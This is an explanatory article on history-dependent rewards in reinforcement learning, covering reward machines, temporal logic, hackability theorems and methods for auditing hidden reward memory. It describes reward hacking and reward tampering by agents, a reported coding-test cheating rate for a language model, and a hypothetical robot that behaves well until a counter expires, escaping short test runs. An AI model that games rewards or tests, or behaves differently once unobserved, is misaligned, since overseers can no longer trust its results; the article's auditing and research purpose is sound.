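# Reward functions that depend on history: the exploits they create and how to audit them

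## What a history-dependent reward is and how it is written down

A history-dependent reward function can give a learning agent different rewards for the same step, depending on what happened earlier. Examples include a bonus for the tenth parcel of the day and a reward that grows with every error-free hour. Both need a record of the past, such as the parcel count or the length of the error-free streak, and the agent's actions change that record. Anyone judging whether such a reward is safe to optimise therefore has to inspect the record as well as the amounts awarded.

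### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The usual model of its environment is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, after which the environment returns to a starting state.

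Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards in a run with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ to the return, and the same reward on the second step adds 0.9.

A memoryless (Markov) reward is a function $r(s,a,s')$ of only the current state, the action and the next state. A history-dependent (non-Markovian) reward can depend on the whole run so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines the reward function over the full sequence of states and actions, so memoryless rewards are the special case that depends only on the last step.

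### A payment that position alone cannot make

The standard example in this literature is a robot that fetches coffee and delivers it to an office. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the example and drew the building as a grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12 by 9 grid, where the state is the robot's position and the actions are the four directions. The coffee machine is at (3,6) and the office is at (4,4). The designer wants to give a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office after visiting the coffee machine, and 0 otherwise.

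Suppose the robot starts at (4,6), next to the coffee machine and two squares from the office, and consider three runs.

- The direct run goes down twice and enters the office with no coffee. It should earn 0.
- The detour goes left to the coffee machine and right again, back to the starting square, and stops. It should also earn 0.
- The delivery is the detour followed by the direct run. It should earn 1 on its last step.

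The last step of the delivery, from (4,5) to (4,4), is also the last step of the direct run, so a memoryless reward must be the same for both. Placing rewards elsewhere on the route doesn't help, because a memoryless reward assigns one fixed number to each step, and the delivery contains exactly the steps of the other two runs. The delivery's return is therefore the return of the detour plus $\gamma^2$ times the return of the direct run, which is $0 + \gamma^2 \cdot 0 = 0$. Adding a reward at the coffee machine makes the total positive, but then the robot also gets a reward for coffee that it never delivers.

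Whether a reward is history-dependent depends on how the state is described. If the state included a sensor for "carrying coffee", the same reward would be memoryless. A designer can therefore create history dependence by accident, by leaving something out of the state.

Some tasks defeat memoryless rewards in a more general way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for each of three ways of stating a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, a ranking of runs) there are cases that no memoryless reward captures. One of their examples has two states and two actions. The designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states, and wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good and better than the fourth. Any memoryless reward that makes the three optimal makes the fourth optimal as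 well. (If the designer will settle for the three being merely better than the fourth, and not equal to each other, a memoryless reward does exist.)

Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. Without access to the history, an agent that sees only current requests and deliveries may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort it takes to make. They fix this by adding one variable that records whether an order is outstanding.

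### The reward machine

That extra variable is the reward memory, the stored information that a history-dependent reward uses in addition to the current step. In principle, the memory could be the entire history. Gaon and Brafman reject that as too complex for practical use because the number of possible histories is unlimited, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning. The coffee robot only needs to remember whether it has visited the coffee machine yet.

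A reward machine stores such facts in a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads events. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a reward machine keeps enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into an ordinary one. The parts for the coffee robot are as follows.

- The machine states are $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (coffee collected) and $u_2$ (coffee delivered). Reaching $u_2$ ends the episode.
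- The start state is $u_0$, and the machine returns to it at the beginning of every episode.
- The labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ turns a raw step into a set of named events. It gives {coffee} when the robot arrives at (3,6), {office} when it arrives at (4,4), and the empty set for the other squares on this route.
- The transition function $\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$ takes the current machine state and the events, and gives the next machine state.
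- The reward output $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$ takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The last two functions fit in a small table.

| Machine state | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | {coffee} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | {office} | $u_2$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

Parac and colleagues give the delivery run from above as their sample history. Step by step, the machine does this with it:

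| Step | Robot arrives at | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | none | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | none | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | (4,4) | {office} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 1 |

On the direct run, the machine reads an empty set and then {office}, stays in $u_0$ throughout, and gives no reward. The final step is the same in both runs but the reward differs, as the designer wanted.

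Published definitions differ in details that matter when comparing papers. The machine above outputs plain numbers, which makes it a "simple" reward machine in the fuller treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*. The general kind outputs a whole reward function from each machine state, so the reward can also depend on raw positions and actions. Their reward machine for the coffee task also ends the episode with no reward if the robot steps on one of the building's decorations and breaks it. Parac and colleagues designate one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure that the robot cannot undo.

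A reward machine with a single state can express any memoryless reward. Reward machines can also express a history-dependent reward if it sorts histories into finitely many classes by patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise, which covers sequences, loops and conditions. For example, a reward machine can give a bonus for the third visit to a square by using four states to represent zero, one, two and three visits. A reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits instead needs a machine with counters or a stack, of the kind that Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) compare in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*.

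### The product process

The reward machine gives the designer a compact way to write the reward down. To analyse it, or to train on it with ordinary methods, one more construction helps: treat the environment and the machine as a single system whose state is the pair $\langle s,u \rangle$. This is the product process. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u' \rangle \mid \langle s,u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

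for as long as the episode is running, and its reward is

$$r'(\langle s,u \rangle, a, \langle s',u' \rangle) = \delta_r(u, L(s,a,s')).$$

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and events determine the machine state by a fixed rule. The right-hand side of the reward formula contains only $u$, $s$, $a$ and $s'$, which all belong to the current step of the product, so the reward is memoryless there. The move from (4,5) to (4,4), which was one step with two possible rewards, is now two different steps, with reward 0 from $\langle (4,5), u_0 \rangle$ and reward 1 from $\langle (4,5), u_1 \rangle$.

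Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original task with its reward machine, and vice versa. The product is larger, however. The office has 108 squares and the machine has three states, so there are at most 324 pairs. Enlarging the state until the reward becomes memoryless is a much older idea than reward machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) calls it the traditional way around the problem and credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with defining such decision processes in 1996.

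A policy for the product can read the machine state, and it needs to on the delivery route, because at (4,6) the robot should go left if the machine is in $u_0$ and down if it is in $u_1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return from (4,6) is 0.729 in $u_0$, where the delivery takes four steps, and 0.9 in $u_1$, where two steps remain. The difference of 0.171 is the value of having the record read "coffee collected", and training favours any behaviour that produces that record, whether or not the robot has collected coffee.

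*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) objects to how the product is normally used, because an algorithm that treats each pair as one indivisible state loses the distinction between how the world moves and how the machine moves. The objection is about learning, but it applies to auditing too. An auditor wants to know whether a change in reward came from the robot moving or from the record changing, and should therefore keep the two halves of the pair visible.

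### Saying the same thing in temporal logic

Designers do not always draw the machine by hand. Many start from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for describing sequences of states, and which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them are enough here:

- Next: "X coffee" holds if the robot is at the coffee machine one step from now.
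- Eventually: "F office" holds if the robot is in the office now or at some later step.
- Always: "G not decoration" holds if the robot never steps on a decoration from now on.
- Until: "(not office) U coffee" holds if the robot keeps out of the office until it reaches the coffee machine, and does at some point reach it.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) states that a run satisfies an "until" formula only if the awaited event happens at some time and the forbidden event is absent at every step before then. The first requirement is easy to forget. A robot that stands still forever stays out of the forbidden office but still fails, because the awaited event never happens.

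The full coffee task is F(coffee and F office), which means that the robot reaches the coffee machine at some point and eventually reaches the office from there. This matches the reward machine above, and both allow the robot to pass through the office before it fetches the coffee. The similar formula "(not office) U coffee, and F office" does not allow this.

LTL describes infinite runs. Its variant LTLf uses the same notation for finite runs, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) adopts it because training episodes end after a fixed number of steps. This change affects what formulas mean. For example, "G F office" means "always eventually in the office", so over an infinite run the robot must keep returning to the office forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that over a finite run, the same formula requires only that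 the robot be in the office at the last step.

Some formulas that an endless run can satisfy are impossible to satisfy in a finite one. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, gives an example, adapted here to the robot. The formula requires the robot to visit the coffee machine at least once, to visit the office after every coffee visit, to visit the coffee machine after every office visit, and never to be in both places at once. The robot can satisfy this by moving between the two forever, but no finite run can satisfy it because the last visit of the episode has no visit after it.

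"Next" (X) also behaves differently at the final step of a finite run, where "X anything" is false because there is no next step. This affects specifications like the one in Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, where a robot must collect coffee and mail in either order, return to the office and then stay stopped, all without touching a decoration. Their formula puts "X G stop" after the arrival in the office. A robot that arrives on the last step of the episode has done the errand but fails the formula, which requires at least one more step.

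### Exploits

An exploit is behaviour that raises the specified return while serving the designer's actual aim less well. Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal test for this in 2022, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it. Under this test, a stand-in reward is hackable relative to the true reward if some policy scores strictly higher than another under the stand-in but strictly lower under the true reward.

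One wrong entry in the table for the coffee task is enough to meet the test. Suppose the designer wants repeated deliveries and, instead of ending the episode when the robot enters the office in state $u_1$, keeps the machine in $u_1$. The correct entry would be $u_0$, so that the next reward requires fresh coffee. After its first delivery, the robot can make the round trip to the coffee machine, which takes six steps, delivers one new cup and earns 1. Or it can step out of the office and back in three times, which also takes six steps but delivers no new cups and earns 3.

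Trained systems still find openings like this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of learning systems that reached solutions their developers had not expected, many by exploiting a reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews evidence from current language models. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to give it a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to favour mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and several later models mentioned them excessively. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding test. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit rewards more often, and on SpecBench, a benchmark that Rogero cites, stronger models did so less. Most of the recent cases involve gameable tests and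 learned graders, where nobody had written the reward's memory down as a machine that a reviewer could read.

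## Whether memory in a reward creates exploits of its own kind

The best-known reward exploits involve no reward memory at all. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. If $d(s)$ is the distance to the goal, a reward of this type has the form

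$$r(s,a,s') = \max(0,\ d(s) - d(s')),$$

which depends only on the current step. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and each metre of approach earns 1. Riding straight there earns 100. A circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle 20 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it 20 metres away on the other, so each lap earns 20. After six laps the agent has earned 120 and is back where it started. (This ignores discounting. Charging for retreat at the same rate, roughly what potential-based shaping does, removes the profit.)

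The other standard case is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets that reappear some time after each hit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the agent that spun in circles collecting these targets instead of following the track. The game has to keep track of which targets are currently missing, but that memory is part of the game rather than the reward, since the targets would still vanish and come back if the score were deleted. The reward is memoryless because the points for a hit depend only on whether the boat is touching a target now.

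Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, but say the boundary between them is fuzzy. The boat is an example, because a designer could change either the game, so that targets stay down, or the score, so that each target counts once per race. The second change makes the reward history-dependent, since it requires a record of past hits, so memory in a reward can prevent an exploit as well as create one.

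There is also a general argument against treating these exploits as a separate kind. Any reward with finite memory is memoryless in the product process, whose state includes the reward's memory as well as the environment. An agent that farms a counter is then maximising an ordinary misspecified reward in a somewhat larger environment. This is mathematically correct, and it lets an auditor reuse every tool that works on memoryless rewards. But in the product process, a change in the record is as much a change of state as a change in the world is, while the designer usually cares only about the world.

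### A criterion

Memory in a reward can change what information an optimal policy needs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relies on the standard result that, for memoryless rewards with discounting and no fixed end to the run, some policy that uses only the current state achieves the highest expected return. Other optimal policies may act differently on different visits to the same state, but their expected return is no higher.

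A history-dependent reward carries no such guarantee. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the specified reward $r$, and compare the best policy of any sort with the best policy that looks only at the state of the world:

$$\Delta = \max_{\text{all } \pi} J_r(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ using only } s} J_r(\pi).$$

A memoryless reward has $\Delta = 0$. If $\Delta > 0$, every optimal policy acts differently in identical world states because the past differs. Whether that is a fault depends on the designer's aim. If a memoryless reward on the world state could express that aim, the aim does not require the difference in behavior. If the optimal policies also do worse by that aim, the result is a kind of exploit that no memoryless reward could force.

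A small example has all of these features. Every night the wind covers two solar panels with sand, and every morning a robot has time to clear one of them. Clearing the large panel yields 2 units of electricity that day, and clearing the small one yields 1. The designer wants only electricity. The reward equals the day's yield, except that the robot earns nothing for clearing the panel it cleared the day before. The designer added this rule to stop the robot from earning a second reward by sweeping a panel it had just cleared.

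The world is the same every morning, so the best policy for the designer's aim is to clear the large panel every day. The reward memory holds the name of the panel cleared last. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return under the specified reward | Return by the designer's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Large panel every day | 2 | 20 |
| Small panel every day | 1 | 10 |
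| Large panel with probability 0.52 each day | 8.26 | 15.2 |
| Alternate, starting with the large panel | 15.26 | 15.26 |

Alternating is the only optimal policy under the specified reward, with a return of $(2 + 0.9)/(1 - 0.81) = 15.26$. The best policy that doesn't use the record is to randomise, which earns 8.26, so $\Delta$ is about 7. Alternating scores 4.74 less than clearing the large panel every day when both are measured by the designer's aim.

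A memoryless reward could have done more damage than this. If the designer had swapped the two numbers by mistake, the robot would clear the small panel every day and lose 10. The criterion identifies a form of exploit but doesn't measure how bad it is.

If runs end after a fixed number of steps, even a memoryless reward can call for different actions in the same place. A robot should set out for a large distant reward with twenty steps left, but take a small nearby one with three left. An auditor applying the criterion therefore has to count the remaining time as part of the world state before comparing. An agent that sees only part of the world may also need to remember what it saw earlier, whatever the reward. The auditor also has to know what the designer's aim depends on. The coffee robot, for example, should act differently with and without a cup.

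### What a record changes for a reviewer

If a reviewer reads the solar robot's log one step at a time, every entry shows the robot doing useful work and receiving the correct yield for it. The reviewer finds the loss only by asking why the robot didn't clear the large panel on the second day, and the reason is in the first day's entries.

Step-by-step review can also miss exploits in memoryless rewards, since no single moment of the bicycle's circle looks wrong. But for a memoryless reward, a table with one amount for each step, together with the environment's transition probabilities, determines the return of every policy, so a patient reviewer can use it to find the circle. A history-dependent reward has no such table until the reviewer adds the state of the record to each row.

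The agent can also reset or alter the record. This kind of exploit is not entirely specific to rewards with memory either, because an agent can corrupt a reward that has none. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess. It also describes a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering, including tampering with the memory registers that store the reward signal, as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, since a reward could in principle forbid tampering if the effects of tampering showed up in the state.

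With memory, a single corruption can keep producing reward after it ends. Compare a reward of 1 for each step on which an inspection light is green with a reward machine that gives 1 on every step once the robot has passed inspection. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fooling the detector for one step adds 1 to the discounted return under the first reward and $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ under the second, even if the detector works perfectly from then on.

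### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues used their test for hackability to ask when a designer can safely optimise a proxy, or stand-in reward. A pair of rewards is unhackable on a set of policies if no two of those policies come out in opposite orders. Two cases meet this condition without being of much interest. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they put all the policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Their main theorem rules out anything else on large sets of policies:

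*If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent on it.*

Roughly, a set of policies is open if any sufficiently small change to a member's action probabilities gives another member of the set. The set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state contains an open set, as do the set of all policies within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best return and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by assuming that training will produce only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

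The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent does each thing:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the space of these visit counts, the policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces of two rewards cross at some policy, then a small step in a suitable direction raises one return and lowers the other. To avoid this everywhere, the surfaces have to coincide, and then the two rewards order all policies alike.

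Exploits are easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The two rewards never rank any two of the eight combinations in opposite orders. This changes if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 1.2 under both rewards. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen is worth 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, as the theorem requires.

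Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, for every reward there is another, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, and calls the omission a minor oversight.

Does the theorem carry over to rewards on whole histories? Skalse and colleagues restrict their results to memoryless rewards in finite environments. But their argument for agents that can use the past in choosing actions needs very little from the reward, and it seems to go through unchanged:

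1. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy $\pi^*$ is best under both and some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both. (Bounded rewards with discounting, in a finite environment, guarantee that best and worst policies exist.)
2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a biased coin at the start, follows $\pi^*$ for the whole run with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise follows $\pi_\perp$. Its expected return is $\lambda J(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_\perp)$ under any reward whatever, with or without memory.
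3. Take any other policy $\pi$. Under the first reward it matches $\pi_\alpha$ for exactly one $\alpha$, and under the second it matches $\pi_\beta$ for exactly one $\beta$.
4. If $\alpha \neq \beta$, the mixture halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards give the same order.

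This argument doesn't work when the agent sees only the state of the world and the reward depends on a hidden record, because the agent can't remember the result of the coin toss. The return is also no longer linear in the visit counts of world states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general theorem that doesn't need linearity. It relies on expected return being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. This also holds for a reward machine with finitely many states, so the theorem's conclusion very probably applies there too, although the paper states it for memoryless rewards.

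Nearly every proxy is hackable on a large set of policies, whether or not the reward has memory. Memory enlarges the set of policies that matter. The solar robot has only two deterministic policies that ignore the record, and the specified reward ranks them correctly, scoring them 2 and 1 where the aim gives 20 and 10. Once the robot can read the record, it can alternate, and the specified reward scores alternating far above the policy that the designer wants. Hiding the record from the robot would not fully solve this, because the randomising policy in the table also scores higher than the large panel under the specified reward and lower under the aim.

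The office robot has four actions and 108 squares, which allows $4^{108}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{65}$. Adding a three-state reward machine raises the number to $4^{324}$, or about $10^{195}$. A designer who has checked that a proxy ranks the smaller set sensibly therefore knows very little about how it ranks the larger one.

The theorem has limited practical weight because one inversion of any size makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if it is between two policies that training might never reach. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest counting only inversions above some size $\varepsilon$. The solar example would still count as hackable at any reasonable $\varepsilon$, and training would push directly toward alternating, since that is the optimum.

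### Tasks that need the memory

Some reasonable aims require memory in the reward, so none of this is a reason to avoid it altogether. Abel and colleagues give a case with two states and two actions in which the designer accepts a policy if and only if it takes different actions in the two states. For example, suppose a robot walks back and forth between rooms A and B, and on each visit leaves the light on or off. The designer wants exactly one room lit and doesn't care which. The state records only which room the robot is in.

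Let a memoryless reward give $x_{\text{on}}$ or $x_{\text{off}}$ in room A, and $y_{\text{on}}$ or $y_{\text{off}}$ in room B. Starting in A, the policy "on in A, off in B" has return

$$V_{\text{on,off}} = \frac{x_{\text{on}} + \gamma\, y_{\text{off}}}{1-\gamma^2},$$

and the other three policies have returns of the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

$$V_{\text{on,off}} + V_{\text{off,on}} = V_{\text{on,on}} + V_{\text{off,off}},$$

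because both sides contain each of the four rewards exactly once. If the two acceptable policies were both better than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of numbers works, even if the designer doesn't mind one acceptable policy scoring higher than the other.

A reward machine that stores the last action solves the problem by giving 1 whenever the current action differs from the previous one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both acceptable policies earn $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ and the other two earn 0. Here $\Delta = 0$ because the robot can earn the maximum by always leaving the light on in A and off in B, without looking at the record. So a reward can have memory without giving the agent any reason to act on that memory, and the criterion distinguishes this harmless case from the solar panel case.

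Cases like this aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, memoryless rewards could express only some of the sets. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable memoryless reward or reports that none exists. It compares the visit counts of each acceptable policy with those of policies that differ from it by one action, and solves a linear program. If the environment is small and fully known, the algorithm is worth running before adding memory to a reward. Its answer may not transfer to other environments, though, since they also prove that a task can have a suitable memoryless reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

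Skalse and Abate find three broad classes of task that memoryless rewards mostly can't express.

- Tasks with several objectives reduce to one memoryless reward only if the designer wants a fixed weighted sum. Suppose the designer instead wants to maximise whichever of two totals is lower. Then the better choice now can depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.
- Aversion to risk is out of reach for a similar reason. A designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but whether a particular gamble is worth taking can depend on the winnings so far. For $\gamma \geq 0.5$, they prove that if a second memoryless reward ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as the first, its returns are only a rescaled and shifted copy of the first's.
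- Tasks about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", have a suitable memoryless reward in each particular environment but generally none that works in every environment.

Running totals can supply what a risk-averse designer needs, but they don't help with the last class, since a record of what happened doesn't show what would have been possible. Amodei and colleagues add that when a robot sees the world only through sensors, some reward on its actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that reward often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it.

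How far memory extends the range of objectives a reward can express depends on the form it takes. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective for agents that act on the current state alone. Reward machines and LTL can each express some orderings of policies that the other can't. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in a strict order. A discounted reward machine can't reproduce the sudden jump in the probability of success when a small chance of failure on each step falls to zero. Under "never enter the server room", a policy with a 0.1% chance of entering on each step fails almost surely over an endless run, while a policy with no chance always succeeds. A reward machine gives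 the two nearly the same return if the chance is small enough.

Subramani and colleagues show that even a reward that can be any function of the whole run can't express the goal "make this outcome at least 50% likely, with no preference among higher probabilities", because any extra reward for the outcome also favours pushing its probability above 50%. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable to optimise in general.

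### Any policy maximises some history-based reward

History-based rewards are so expressive that every policy is optimal for at least one of them. For any policy, a reward can give the agent 0 whenever its action is one that the policy might take after the same history, and −1 otherwise. The policy always earns 0, the maximum, so it is optimal. Skalse and colleagues use the memoryless version of this construction to show that any policy based on the current state is optimal for some memoryless reward, and they credit Leike and colleagues with the version for histories.

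Some policies can be the only optimal behaviour under a history-based reward but not under a memoryless one. For example, an office robot might deliver coffee properly for 1,000 steps and then start blocking the door. If the state contains no clock, no memoryless reward makes this the only optimal behaviour, because some policy that acts the same way on every visit to a square does at least as well. A history-based reward can do it with just a counter that stops at 1,000.

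An auditor learns less from a test run when the reward depends on the counter. If the reward has no memory and the robot follows an optimal state-based policy, an auditor who watches it in all 108 squares has seen everything it will ever do. The counter has 1,001 possible values, which makes 108,108 combinations of square and count. A trial of 999 steps never reaches the one counter value at which the robot's behaviour changes, even if it covers the whole building.

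## Finding the memory in a reward and writing it out

To test a history-dependent reward properly, an auditor must first list every piece of reward memory, starting from the training code if it is available. The list includes any variable that the reward function reads and whose value carries over from one step to the next. Many of these variables are stored outside the reward function, for example in a wrapper that rescales rewards or in a log that a grader reads.

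### Where reward memory sits

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, use a general form that fits every item on such a list:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $h$ is the memory, $h_0$ is its starting value, $\delta$ is its update rule and $R$ is the reward. In one of their test tasks, Charger, the agent moves around a plane with a charging zone and a treasure zone. The memory is a charge level that starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 for each step in the charging zone, up to a maximum of 1. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge level, so after 25 steps of charging, each step there gives 0.5.

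For each item, the auditor should write down $h_0$, $\delta$ and $R$, what resets the memory, and whether the agent can observe it. Typical answers follow, though the code being audited may differ.

| Memory | What changes it | What resets it | Can the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter (parcels delivered) | Each counted event | End of the episode, or a payout | Only if the designer adds it to the state |
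| Flag (key collected) | One event | End of the episode | Sometimes indirectly, if the agent can sense the key |
| Streak (steps without an error) | Every step | An error, or the end of the episode | Rarely |
| Visit table (places already seen) | Each new place | Often nothing until training ends | Rarely, because the table is large |
| Running average of past rewards, used as a baseline | Every reward | Often nothing until training ends | Rarely |
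| Grader that reads a whole conversation | Every message from either side | A new conversation | The transcript, but not the grader's impression of it |

Visit tables and running averages need particular care because they often carry over from one episode to the next. When they do, the reward for an episode depends on earlier episodes, and a product process that resets the memory each time describes the wrong system. These memories are also easy to add without noticing. For example, *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) suggests an optional bonus for reaching any new combination of environment state and memory state. That bonus needs a second memory, a table of the combinations already seen.

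A running average counts as reward memory only if it changes the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Many training algorithms subtract a baseline, which can be a running average, to make their estimates of how to adjust the policy less noisy. If the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen, subtracting it leaves the expected adjustment unchanged. The auditor has to check whether the code uses the average in the reward itself or as a baseline.

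When a person or a language model grades the agent, part of the reward's memory may be impossible to identify directly. Early and colleagues point out that someone watching a recording of an agent may judge later events in light of earlier ones, because of mood or known biases such as the peak-end rule (people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end). A language model that grades a long conversation could have similar dependencies, and no variable in the code would correspond to them.

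### Testing for memory that nobody declared

The basic test for undeclared memory is to look for two recorded steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Hyde and Santos (2024) call this a reward conflict in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. The coffee robot's last step into the office is an example.

A conflict shows that the reward depends on history or is noisy. To find out which, the auditor repeats the whole history, not just the last step. Suppose ten repeats of the delivery all give a reward of 1 and ten repeats of the direct run all give 0. If each reward were a fair coin toss independent of history, the chance of this exact result would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If repeats of the *same* history give different rewards, the reward is noisy. It may also depend on history, in which case the average reward differs between histories.

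An auditor who has the reward code can easily repeat a history by applying the code to a recorded run as many times as needed, without the environment. Otherwise, the environment has to follow the same path again, which may not happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* includes a simulated farm, Harvest, where random changes make any particular run unlikely to recur. A method that averaged out noise by repeating runs got stuck there while trying to collect just five samples.

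Before repeating an episode for comparison, the auditor should restore the memory to the same starting value. If a visit table carries over between episodes, the second of two identical episodes earns less than the first, and the difference looks like noise. Comparing raw states is also safer than comparing named events, because two runs with identical event names may differ in ways the labelling function ignores.

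Exact repeats are rare when states are continuous, so the auditor needs a statistical test. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* and applied it to data from mobile health studies. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the memoryless assumption amounts to a set of conditional-independence statements about observations separated by different numbers of steps. Roughly, under the assumption, the past doesn't help predict the future once the present is known. The test combines a model that predicts forwards in time with one that predicts backwards, and rejects the assumption if a statistic computed from them is too far from zero. An auditor can include the reward among the observations, but a rejection alone doesn't show whether the memory is in the reward or in the environment.

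Failing to find a conflict proves little, because the data may never include the histories that would reveal one. If the coffee robot always collects coffee before it goes to the office, its logs fit the rule "give reward 1 for entering the office with coffee" and the memoryless rule "give reward 1 for entering the office" equally well, even though every run takes the reward machine through all of its states.

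Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that more data from a policy never changes the odds between two candidate models if both give the same probability to everything that can happen under that policy. For example, an auditor who starts at 50:50 is still at 50:50 after a million runs.

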